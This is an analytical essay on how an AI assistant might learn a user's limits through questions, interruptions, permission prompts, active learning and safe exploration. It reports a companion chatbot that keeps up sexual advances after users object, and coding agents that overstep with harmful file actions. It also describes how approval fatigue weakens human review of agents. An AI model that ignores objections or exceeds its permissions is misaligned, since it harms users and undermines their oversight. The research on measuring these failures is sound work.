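The main alternative, the method of constant stimuli, tests levels above and below the threshold and looks for the one that people call painful half the time. It takes longer, and the extra stimuli can tire people or make them more sensitive. It also requires the researcher to hurt them repeatedly. An assistant that used this method with real purchases would have to deliberately exceed the person's limit many times. It could ask about imagined purchases of $80, $20 and $55 in mixed order without spending anything, but the person would then be predicting their reactions.

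### When people object and nothing changes

The companion chatbot Replika shows what can happen when people do object. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language Google Play Store reviews of the app, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800 to analyse.

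The researchers sorted the complaints by what had happened. A review could go into more than one category.

| Category | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent misbehaviour | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photo exchange | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual advances used to sell subscriptions | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety measures that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Misbehaviour early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
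| Inappropriate role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The first and fourth categories come closest to counting objections that had no effect. Users said the chatbot's advances continued after they told it "no" or "stop", voted down its messages, or chose a setting such as friend or brother to keep the relationship platonic. The exact number is uncertain because the definition of persistent misbehaviour doesn't require that the user had objected, and some reviews may be in both categories. Together, the two categories cover 177 to 262 reviews, or 22% to 33% of the complaints. Persistent misbehaviour alone accounts for 37% when reviews with too little detail are left out.

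These are shares of complaints, so we can't use them to estimate how often Replika ignored its users' objections in general. Someone whose "no" worked had less reason to write an angry review. We also can't work out from the total how many users minded. If 40% of the people who minded wrote a review that ended up in the sample, 800 complaints would mean 2,000 such people, but if 1% did, it would mean 80,000. The human readers also checked only the reviews that the language model had flagged, so the count leaves out any complaints the model missed.

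*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the same chatbot and found that it behaved harmfully in 29.3% of 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had shared on Reddit. By comparison, the 800 harassment complaints were about 0.5% of the Google Play reviews. The gap is partly due to the study's much broader definition of harm, which included verbal abuse and misinformation, but people also tend to share the conversations they find most striking. Neither percentage is a good estimate of what an ordinary user experienced, because both depend on who chose to post.

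Self-selected reviews are better evidence that something happens, and of the forms it takes. Changes over time can also be informative if the same kinds of people keep posting. Namvarpour and colleagues found that the share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at just under 3%, around the time the app extended erotic selfies to male avatars in December 2022. The share fell sharply after the developers restricted sexual features in early 2023. Press coverage at the time may also have affected who wrote reviews, but the timing fits a real change in what users were seeing.

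If an assistant that learns from objections ignores them, it also makes its later evidence less reliable. A user who has said "no" several times without effect has little reason to say it again. Some of these users will put up with the behaviour and others will delete the app. If the developer counts only objections made in the chat, both groups will seem to have stopped minding.

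## What does being asked cost?

The worked examples set the cost of a question at $1. The real cost depends heavily on what the person is doing when the question arrives. It also changes from one question to the next, because people who get a lot of questions tend to answer less carefully.

### Interruptions

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German students, played a human resources manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a pretend supervisor phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people finished the interrupted rounds in 20 to 21 minutes, compared with 23 for the uninterrupted round, and made no more errors. But they rated their stress at about 9 on a 20-point scale, up from 7, and reported more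 frustration, time pressure and effort. Questions related to the work were no less stressful than unrelated ones.

A designer who looked only at output might miss how the questions affected these people. By contrast, the working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reported that interruptions made tasks take longer but did not affect stress, pressure or flow.

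Frequent interruptions may also slow people down when nobody is interrupting them. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, taught people a five-step task with digits and interrupted it with a letter task, 24 times for one group and 214 times for another. The heavily interrupted group got better at picking up where they had left off, and lost their place 4% of the time instead of 14%. But on uninterrupted tasks, they took 1.46 seconds per step, compared with 1.05 seconds for the other group. They were already slower in their first 24 uninterrupted tasks, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to people staying prepared for interruptions they expect. An assistant that constantly asks questions might slow people down in the same way, even while it is quiet.

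Estimates of how long people take to recover from an interruption vary widely. In the laboratory experiment in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, resuming a simple task took about half a second. A review, *Interruption science as a research field*, cites studies in which people took up to 25 minutes to return to what they were doing, and others in which interruptions took up 5% to 28% of work time. For software developers, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. The estimates probably differ partly because the laboratory researchers timed only the next step of a short task, while someone who leaves a report to answer a message may do several other things before going back to it.

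Suppose a person values their time at $30 an hour. Answering a 20-second question then costs them 17 cents. If the question also makes them lose 15 minutes of concentration, the total is $7.67, more than the $7 that a truthful answer about the $40 purchase was worth. The assistant should therefore ask while the person is waiting for a kettle to boil rather than while they are doing their taxes.

The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore has one cost for the interruption and another for the time taken to answer. A question that the AI withdraws before the person answers still incurs the first of these. There is also a cost for every period that a task stays unfinished, which is a reason not to save questions up for too long. But saving them up can help a lot. If each interruption costs five minutes of concentration, five 20-second questions cost $13.33 when they arrive separately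 and $3.33 when they arrive together. (Algorithms that ration questions have to balance these costs.)

### Prompts that people stop reading

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to many questions comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. *Approval fatigue* means reviewing requests less carefully after approving many of them.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through them by reflex.

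That may well be right, but the two percentages don't show it. A plan covers a whole task, so users have more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want a small revision. If 97% of the commands were fine, perfectly careful users would also approve 97%. Measuring how carefully users review commands would require showing them some that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was being studied. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

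The company published these results to justify making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of most prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than usual. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

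The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. People who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts in a session, and they would miss the dangerous command whenever it appeared. I put more weight on the low overall rate than on the decline.

In real projects, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the earlier post, Anthropic says auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, since its classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone too far.

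### What a careless answer is worth

In the $40 purchase example, an answer became worthless once more than about 78% of the people who minded said yes anyway. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers said yes to a dangerous command. They were inattentive rather than polite, but inattention makes an answer less useful in the same way. If people answered a household assistant's prompts like this, it should leave the $40 item alone whatever they said.

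Permission prompts usually concern actions that are much more likely to be acceptable. If there is a 99% chance that a purchase is fine and a $30 loss if it isn't, a truthful answer is worth 30 cents. If the person catches only 13.6% of the bad purchases, the prompt is worth 4 cents, and at 5% it is worth 1.5 cents. Both are less than the 17 cents it costs to spend 20 seconds reading the prompt. But someone who has stopped reading and clicks in two seconds loses less than 2 cents' worth of time.

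Questions also tire people, which the usual formula leaves out because it assumes that a question has no effect on later answers. Suppose that prompts cause the whole fall from 17% to 5%, evenly over 50 prompts. Each prompt then lowers the chance of catching a later problem by 0.24 percentage points. If a command that would do $1,000 of damage comes up later in the session, each needless prompt before it has added about $2.40 to the expected loss. An AI that asks about trivial things can therefore make its important questions less useful.

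A small number of prompts may not have this effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 per prompt. In another group, a model approved eight of the actions automatically, which left ten prompts. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter.

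Participants in Yan's study also distinguished between requests. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling. Participants probably welcomed some of the actions they approved, even though nobody had asked for them, so the 59.6% doesn't measure how often people caught things they minded.

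People who get too many prompts can also turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, which included deleted home directories and leaked passwords. In 80 of the reports, automatic approval was part of the cause, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the command. As with the Replika reviews, these numbers can't show how common the harm is. (Standing rules are a less drastic way to cut the number of prompts, but most of the rules that people wrote in Yan's study told the assistant to ask.)

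### Better prompts take longer to read

If people approve requests because the prompts tell them too little, one remedy is to tell them more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices.

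Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
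| The same information, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The fullest prompts more than halved the number of unsafe approvals, but they took about twice as long and people found them much more demanding. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much the better arrangement helped. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

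Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. If one request in 100 is unsafe, replacing the short description with the consequence-based prompt would add about 28 minutes of reading per 100 requests and prevent about 0.31 unsafe approvals. That is about an hour and a half of extra reading for each unsafe approval prevented. The person would also turn down about six more legitimate requests per 100. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for groceries.

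Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but it probably also helped that half of the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe. People look harder for problems when they keep finding them. A well-behaved assistant makes few bad requests, so its users have little reason to look for them and may be especially likely to miss them.

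### Careless reviewers or better code?

Following the same people over time would avoid the main weakness of the early-versus-late comparison in the Claude Code experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The agents submitted proposed code changes, called pull requests, and the reviewers could approve them, ask for changes or just comment.

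The average approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell by half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, they may have been overloaded, or they may have fallen into the habit of approving. The researchers favour habit combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. Reviewers who had simply come to trust the code could have kept inspecting it as closely as before.

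I find this argument only partly convincing. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find less wrong with it.

The typical pull request did not get smaller over time, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review. Reviewers did not become more lenient about everything either. Between January and June 2025, their approval rate rose from 31% to about 39% for agents' pull requests but fell from 38% to 29% for those written by people in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, though, and this comparison can't distinguish that from reviewers becoming careless.

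If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with the date, but Yu and colleagues found that it rose mainly with the number of agent reviews a person had done. Both increase together for any one reviewer, however, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so their effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. I think reviewers probably became somewhat less careful, but that could account for much less than the full 14.5 points. Even at the end, the approval rate was only 42%.

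Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

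But people check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An AI that learns limits from the answers to its prompts can't learn them from someone who approves without reading, just as it can't learn them from the silence of someone who never opens their card statement.

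### Questions that offend or distress

Some questions are a burden because of their content, even if the AI asks only once. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, say that people asked to put a price on their children, their loyalty to their country or an act of friendship find the question both hard to answer and morally offensive. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded to trade-offs between money and something sacred with outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own values.

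A household assistant could easily run into this problem with the question "What is the most I should spend to keep your dog alive?" The question scores well on the value-of-information formula because one answer would cover every future vet's bill, but many owners would hate to be asked it. Asking is also an action, so a question like this can itself be a crossing, and the assistant can't avoid the harm by asking instead of probing.

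The assistant could ask a narrower question, such as "The vet recommends an operation that costs $900. Shall I book it?" The owner still has to weigh the dog against the money, but they don't have to name a price. I expect this to offend fewer people, although the assistant learns much less from each answer.

Avoiding every personal subject would be a mistake, because a question can be sensitive without being offensive. Research on surveys about trauma and abuse generally finds that most participants tolerate the questions well, though a minority find them upsetting. Those participants had agreed to take part and usually knew the subject in advance, whereas an assistant's question about a prescription might appear without warning during a meeting, with the screen visible to everyone in the room.

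Answering a sensitive question also means handing over information. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give a coding agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email and other personal information. Someone who feels that way may mind telling an assistant about their health even if the question doesn't upset them.

In the same survey, however, 22% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask every time. They may value being asked in itself, because it gives them control over each decision. An assistant that considered only the time they spent answering would ask them too rarely.

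## How do active-learning methods set the price of a question?

An active-learning system, which chooses what to ask, needs a figure for the cost of a question to decide whether another is worth asking. In most of the research, the designer simply picks a number.

Much of this work comes from robotics. A robot that clears plates or drives a car has to learn a person's *reward function*, a formula that scores each possible behaviour by how much the person would like it. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

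R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a behaviour, Φ(ξ) lists its features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and ω lists the weight the person gives each feature. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights. People often struggle to steer a robot arm through a good demonstration, so the robot may instead show them two behaviours and ask which they prefer.

### One round of questioning

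A shopping assistant could use the same method to learn how much a person would pay to get a parcel one day sooner. Suppose its belief about this weight assigns a 25% probability to each of $1, $3, $5 and $7.

The assistant looks at candidate questions, each offering two deliveries, and predicts the person's answer under each of the four weights. The standard model assumes that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close:

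P(first option) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When rewards are measured in dollars, someone who would be $1 better off with an option picks it 73% of the time. If the gain is $3, they pick it 95% of the time, and if it is $9, almost always.

The assistant then works out the expected information gain of each question Q:

I(Q) = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer given ω)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights.

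| Choice offered | Assistant's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical deliveries | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One day sooner for $4 more, or standard | 1 bit | 0.56 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Three days sooner for $12 more, or standard | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

So the assistant asks the third question. If the person chooses to pay the $12, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each weight by the probability that a person with that weight would give this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chance of $1 falls to almost nothing and the chance of $3 to about 2%, while $5 and $7 rise to about 48% and 50%. In the next round, the assistant could offer three days sooner for $18 more, which would help distinguish $5 from $7.

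Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued for choosing questions this way. Many earlier robots used volume removal, which selects questions only by how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. All three questions in the table tie on that measure. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical behaviours always gets the best possible score under volume removal, although the robot would learn nothing from the answer. In their example, a robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer, so it favours pairs that people can tell apart.

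An easy question, in this sense, is only one that the person can answer confidently. They may still resent being asked.

### When the robot should stop

Information gain can't be negative, so a robot that counted nothing else would have no reason to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each question a cost c(Q), which could reflect the time it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot picks the question with the largest

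I(Q) − c(Q)

and their stopping theorem says that it should stop if and only if even the best question scores below zero.

With a cost of 0.5 bits per question, the delivery assistant would ask its first question (0.86 bits) and its second (0.73 bits). It would then be at least 90% sure of the weight and would stop, because no further comparison could yield more than about 0.3 bits.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. If the robot fixes a list of questions in advance, each one adds no more on average than it would have added if asked first. So if the best single question isn't worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost.

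But the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer, rather than following a fixed list, so the theorem can fail. Suppose a person is equally likely to drink coffee or tea, and prefers one of two kinds of that drink. Tea drinkers answer a question about kinds of coffee at random, and coffee drinkers do the same for tea, so either question gains only 0.5 bits. The only other available question is an indirect one that identifies the right drink 89% of the time, which also gains 0.5 bits. If each question costs 0.6 bits, the robot asks nothing under the rule. Yet asking the indirect question and then one about the likelier drink would gain 1.39 bits for a cost of 1.2.

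In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues acknowledge that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the form of diminishing returns that would cover questions chosen in light of earlier answers. They drop an earlier guarantee that choosing one question at a time is close to optimal, but keep the stopping theorem and its proof.

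The theorem also requires that the cost of a question not fall once the person has answered another. When questions interrupt someone, the later ones often cost less than the first, which is why saving questions up can help. If the first question costs 1.1 bits and the next only 0.1, the delivery assistant will never start asking, because a question with two options can't gain more than 1 bit. Its first two questions together would have gained 1.59 bits for a cost of 1.2.

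### Where the price came from

To test the stopping rule, Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a cost that was lower when the two behaviours differed mainly in one feature, and added a constant. They set the constant using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the question at which the robot's estimate had levelled off and recorded the constant that would have made the rule stop there. They then tested the average of these constants on 100 new simulated users, and the rule stopped close to the best point.

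This shows that the rule can stop at about the right time if someone has already set the price to make it do so. But that price depends on when the robot stops learning much, not on how tired or annoyed the person is, so a designer using the same procedure would set the same price for someone with a free afternoon and someone cooking dinner.

There is better evidence that information gain produces easier questions. In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random reward functions, information gain learned faster than volume removal in every task, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. Fifteen people tried two of the tasks, a driving simulation and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people tried a reaching task with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. They rated the information-gain questions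 as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions (p < 0.05). But everyone answered all 30 questions, so these studies didn't test whether people would have liked the robot to stop earlier.

The 2020 follow-up also reduced the number of questions by starting with a demonstration. In simulations of three tasks, a robot that began with one demonstration and then asked 10 questions learned as much as a robot that asked 20 to 35 questions without one. Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 questions. People preferred the second system but did not rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait between questions, which a price based only on answering time would leave out.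 The robot, which was still using volume removal, took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes over the session.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extended the approach to rankings, answers on a scale and questions generated in batches to save time. A more recent version, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot work out from a person's demonstrations which features they neglected, discard what it had inferred about those features, and ask about them. In simulation, the robot's behaviour after five questions scored 13% higher than with the standard method.

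Merker and colleagues also measured how demanding people found the questions. Twelve participants trained a simulated arm to carry coffee, with and without a better starting belief for the robot, and with and without a sentence telling participants which feature to focus on. Both changes improved what the robot learned. The sentence also reduced the workload people reported (p = 0.002). The better starting belief led to better-aimed questions but made no difference to reported workload (p = 0.985). The robot did not use the workload scores, since it chose every question by information gain alone and always asked ten per task.

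Participants watched a simulation of the robot arm in the coffee task because carrying out arbitrary movements for real would have been unsafe. Questions chosen for information gain tend to compare sharply different options, which are harmless only if they are not carried out.

### Different prices for different questions

A designer can also give each type of question its own price. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, studied a learner that can ask whether one behaviour is acceptable (a membership query) or which of two is better (a preference query). Its total cost is

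a × membership queries + b × preference queries

The designer chooses a and b. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that people find comparisons easier and make fewer errors on them, but each comparison gives less information about what is acceptable. They fixed b at 1 and repeatedly doubled a. When the learner inferred a rule for a robot moving around a grid, avoiding each membership query took about two extra comparisons, and in a second task it took about 2.4. Replacing membership queries with comparisons is worthwhile only if people find a membership query at least twice as burdensome as a comparison. The experiments can't show whether they do, because a program gave all the answers.

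Comparisons reveal almost nothing about a person's spending limit, because almost everyone would mind an unapproved $50 purchase more than an unapproved $40 one, whatever their limit is. Only a membership query, such as "Would $50 be all right?", can locate the limit, so penalizing these queries heavily would mostly keep the assistant from learning it.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) based the price of a question on how long people took to answer it. Their system learns to sort words into positive and negative. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick and label the most positive or most negative word in a list, or to rank the list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers recruited people online and excluded those who failed attention checks, which left 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. For a list of n words, picking took about 4.01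 + 0.63n seconds and ranking took about 4.41n − 0.32 seconds.

Multiplying these times by the number of questions the system needed to reach 75% accuracy, with lists of four words, gives the total burden:

| Type of question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

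Ranking needs far fewer questions than picking, but it takes about the same time overall. A designer who counted every question equally would conclude that ranking is clearly better.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' system chooses the type of question with the most expected bits per second. With the measured times, this was ranking ten words, which takes about 44 seconds. When they changed the timing model, the best choice became picking between two words. A designer who guesses how long each type takes could therefore choose the wrong one.

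The response times came from real participants, but the answers in the learning runs were simulated from existing word ratings. Each participant answered only about 50 questions, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about the 191st ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that fatigue could disrupt their model. Participants had also set time aside for the task. If each question interrupted someone for five minutes, the difference between 4 and 44 seconds would hardly matter, and long questions would look even better.

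The time a question takes also differs from the effort it requires. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) had people rate the mental effort of different ways of giving feedback. Setting soft and hard bounds scored 3.75 and ranking all the options scored 2.25, but people trusted the bounds method more. Some people may prefer a harder question that gives them more control, and neither response times nor effort ratings would show that preference.

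### Bits and dollars

Subtracting a cost from an information gain requires both to be in the same units, so someone has to decide how many seconds or dollars a bit is worth. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) tests, among others, a method that weighs information gain against the costs of different requests and includes a scale factor solely to make the two comparable. Dividing bits by seconds avoids this conversion when choosing between questions. But the assistant can't use the ratio to decide when to stop, because some question always has the highest ratio, even if none is worth asking.

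Even a good way to weigh information against the burden of a question would not be enough, because the most informative answer may not change the decision. Researchers have since compared information gain with value of information in language-model assistants, but a small example shows how the two measures can favor different questions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person's limit is $30, a 45% chance that it is $60, and a 45% chance that it is $90. The only upcoming purchase costs $40. As before, the person gains $10 from the purchase if it is within their limit and loses $30 if it isn't. The assistant can ask one question, and the person will answer truthfully.

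| Question | Information gain | What the assistant does next | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you mind $40?" | 0.47 bits | Buys only if the answer is no | $3 |
| "Would you mind $75?" | 0.99 bits | Buys whatever the answer is | $0 |

Without asking, the assistant should buy, for an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $30 = $6. The $40 question raises this to $9 by preventing the one bad outcome. The $75 question gains so many bits because it splits the possibilities almost evenly. But if the person says they would mind $75, the chance that their limit is $30 rises only from 10% to 18%, and buying is still worth about $2.73, so the assistant buys whatever the answer is and gains nothing by asking.

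If each question costs the equivalent of 0.6 bits, an assistant that uses information gain will ask the useless $75 question and never the useful one. Changing the exchange rate between cost and bits doesn't help. The $75 question gains more bits, so the assistant will always prefer it when the two questions cost the same.

Information gain does have an advantage when the designer can't say what decisions lie ahead. If $70 purchases might come up next month, the answer about $75 could be useful. Reducing uncertainty in general makes more sense for a robot that will use its learned reward function in many unforeseen situations than for an assistant that buys from a shopping list.

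Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, argued that a system choosing advertisements needs to be accurate mainly about what a person loves or hates, so they gave extra weight to uncertain items with high predicted scores. With a simulated user, this modestly reduced errors at the extremes. For a spending limit, however, the extremes are usually easy to predict, and the assistant needs to be accurate near the point where its decision changes.

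Value of information can also make an assistant stop too early. Suppose the $40 purchase has to be acceptable to both members of a couple, and each has an independent 50% chance of being happy with it. The assistant should not buy without asking, since the chance that both would be happy is only 25%. If it asks one of them and they say yes, the chance rises to 50%, but buying would still lose an expected $10. Either question alone is therefore worth $0, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead would not ask either partner. But if it asks one partner and then, after a yes, the other, the answers are worth $2.50 for an expected cost of $1.50 at $1 a question.

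## Can a system explore without crossing the limit?

Any search that raises the amount until someone objects, even a cautious one, has to cross the limit to find it. *Safe exploration* is meant to avoid this. The system learns by acting while keeping every action, with high probability, within a constraint it does not fully know. Much of the research concerns robots, because one bad action can wreck the machine.

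### Certifying the next purchase

Sui and colleagues introduced an influential method called SafeOpt in 2015. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents a more selective version called GoOSE. Both methods use a margin, q(x), that measures how far an action x is from breaking the constraint. The margin is positive when the action is safe, zero when it is at the limit, and negative when it crosses the limit. The system gets a noisy measurement of the margin after each action.

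A household assistant could get such a measurement by asking the person after each purchase to score how comfortable they were with the amount, where 0 means "any more and I would have minded". Suppose the person's score falls by one point for every $10 and reaches 0 at $60. The assistant doesn't know this, but it does know that $10 is acceptable, that a score can be wrong by up to half a point, and that an extra dollar never lowers the true score by more than 0.2 points. The 0.2 is the Lipschitz constant, L, which expresses the smoothness assumption that similar purchases get similar scores.

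The assistant spends $10 and gets a score of 5, so the true score is at least 4.5. At 0.2 points per dollar, the score can't fall below 0 within the next $22.50. Every amount up to $32.50 is therefore safe. In general, if l(z) is the lowest plausible margin at an amount z, the assistant can certify any amount x for which

l(z) − L × |x − z| ≥ 0

It then spends the highest amount it has certified and repeats the calculation:

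| Purchase | Score | Lowest plausible score | Highest amount certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | $32.50 |
| $32.50 | 2.75 | 2.25 | $43.75 |
| $43.75 | 1.63 | 1.13 | $49.38 |
| $49.38 | 1.06 | 0.56 | $52.19 |

The steps shrink as the score falls, and the assistant never crosses the limit. It can't get past $55 this way, because the true score there is 0.5 and the error could be that large. If the errors are random, the assistant can get closer to $60 by making more purchases near $55 and averaging the scores. GoOSE does this averaging with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible margins for each action, including untried ones.

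SafeOpt tests actions near the edge of the safe region until it has mapped the whole region. A household assistant built this way would keep making $50 purchases to find the exact limit, even if nothing on the shopping list cost more than $30. GoOSE starts from an action that another algorithm wants to take. If GoOSE has already certified the action as safe, it goes ahead. If the action would be unsafe even on the most optimistic reading of the data, GoOSE rejects it and takes another suggestion. Otherwise, it tests safe actions that would help determine whether the proposed one is safe. It also avoids safe actions that lead to unsafe ones, as a free trial might if it turned into an $80 subscription.

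Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on maps of Mars, where a simulated rover had to find a route without climbing slopes that were too steep. It needed 30% as many measurements as an older method to find its first path, while a rival called SEO needed 38%. But SEO's exploration cost only 0.7% as much as the older method's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. Needing the fewest measurements did not make GoOSE the cheapest while it was learning. (Unlike GoOSE, SEO can't guarantee that it will find a path when one exists.)

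### What the guarantee assumes

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, every action GoOSE takes satisfies the constraint. The proof requires a safe starting point, well-behaved noise and a margin whose rate of change never exceeds the assumed constant.

If the constant is set too low, the guarantee fails. Suppose the assistant in the example had assumed that each dollar lowers the score by at most 0.04 points when the true figure is 0.1. After the first $10 purchase, it would have certified the whole range up to $100 as safe, and its next purchase could have been $40 over the limit. Turchetta and colleagues say that the constant is hard to estimate in practice. Their experiments leave it out and rely on the statistical model's ranges, which are narrower than the theorem requires. The simulated results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't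 strictly cover the version that produced them.

A safe start is harder to find with people than with robots. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption of a safe start crucial, since ensuring safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic, and suggests getting the first safe behaviours from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. A household assistant can always buy nothing, but then it gets no score to learn from. And if limits often start close to zero, as Bacudo's survey suggests, even a $10 purchase may cross the limit. For many people, the safe start would have to come from a question or a standing rule.

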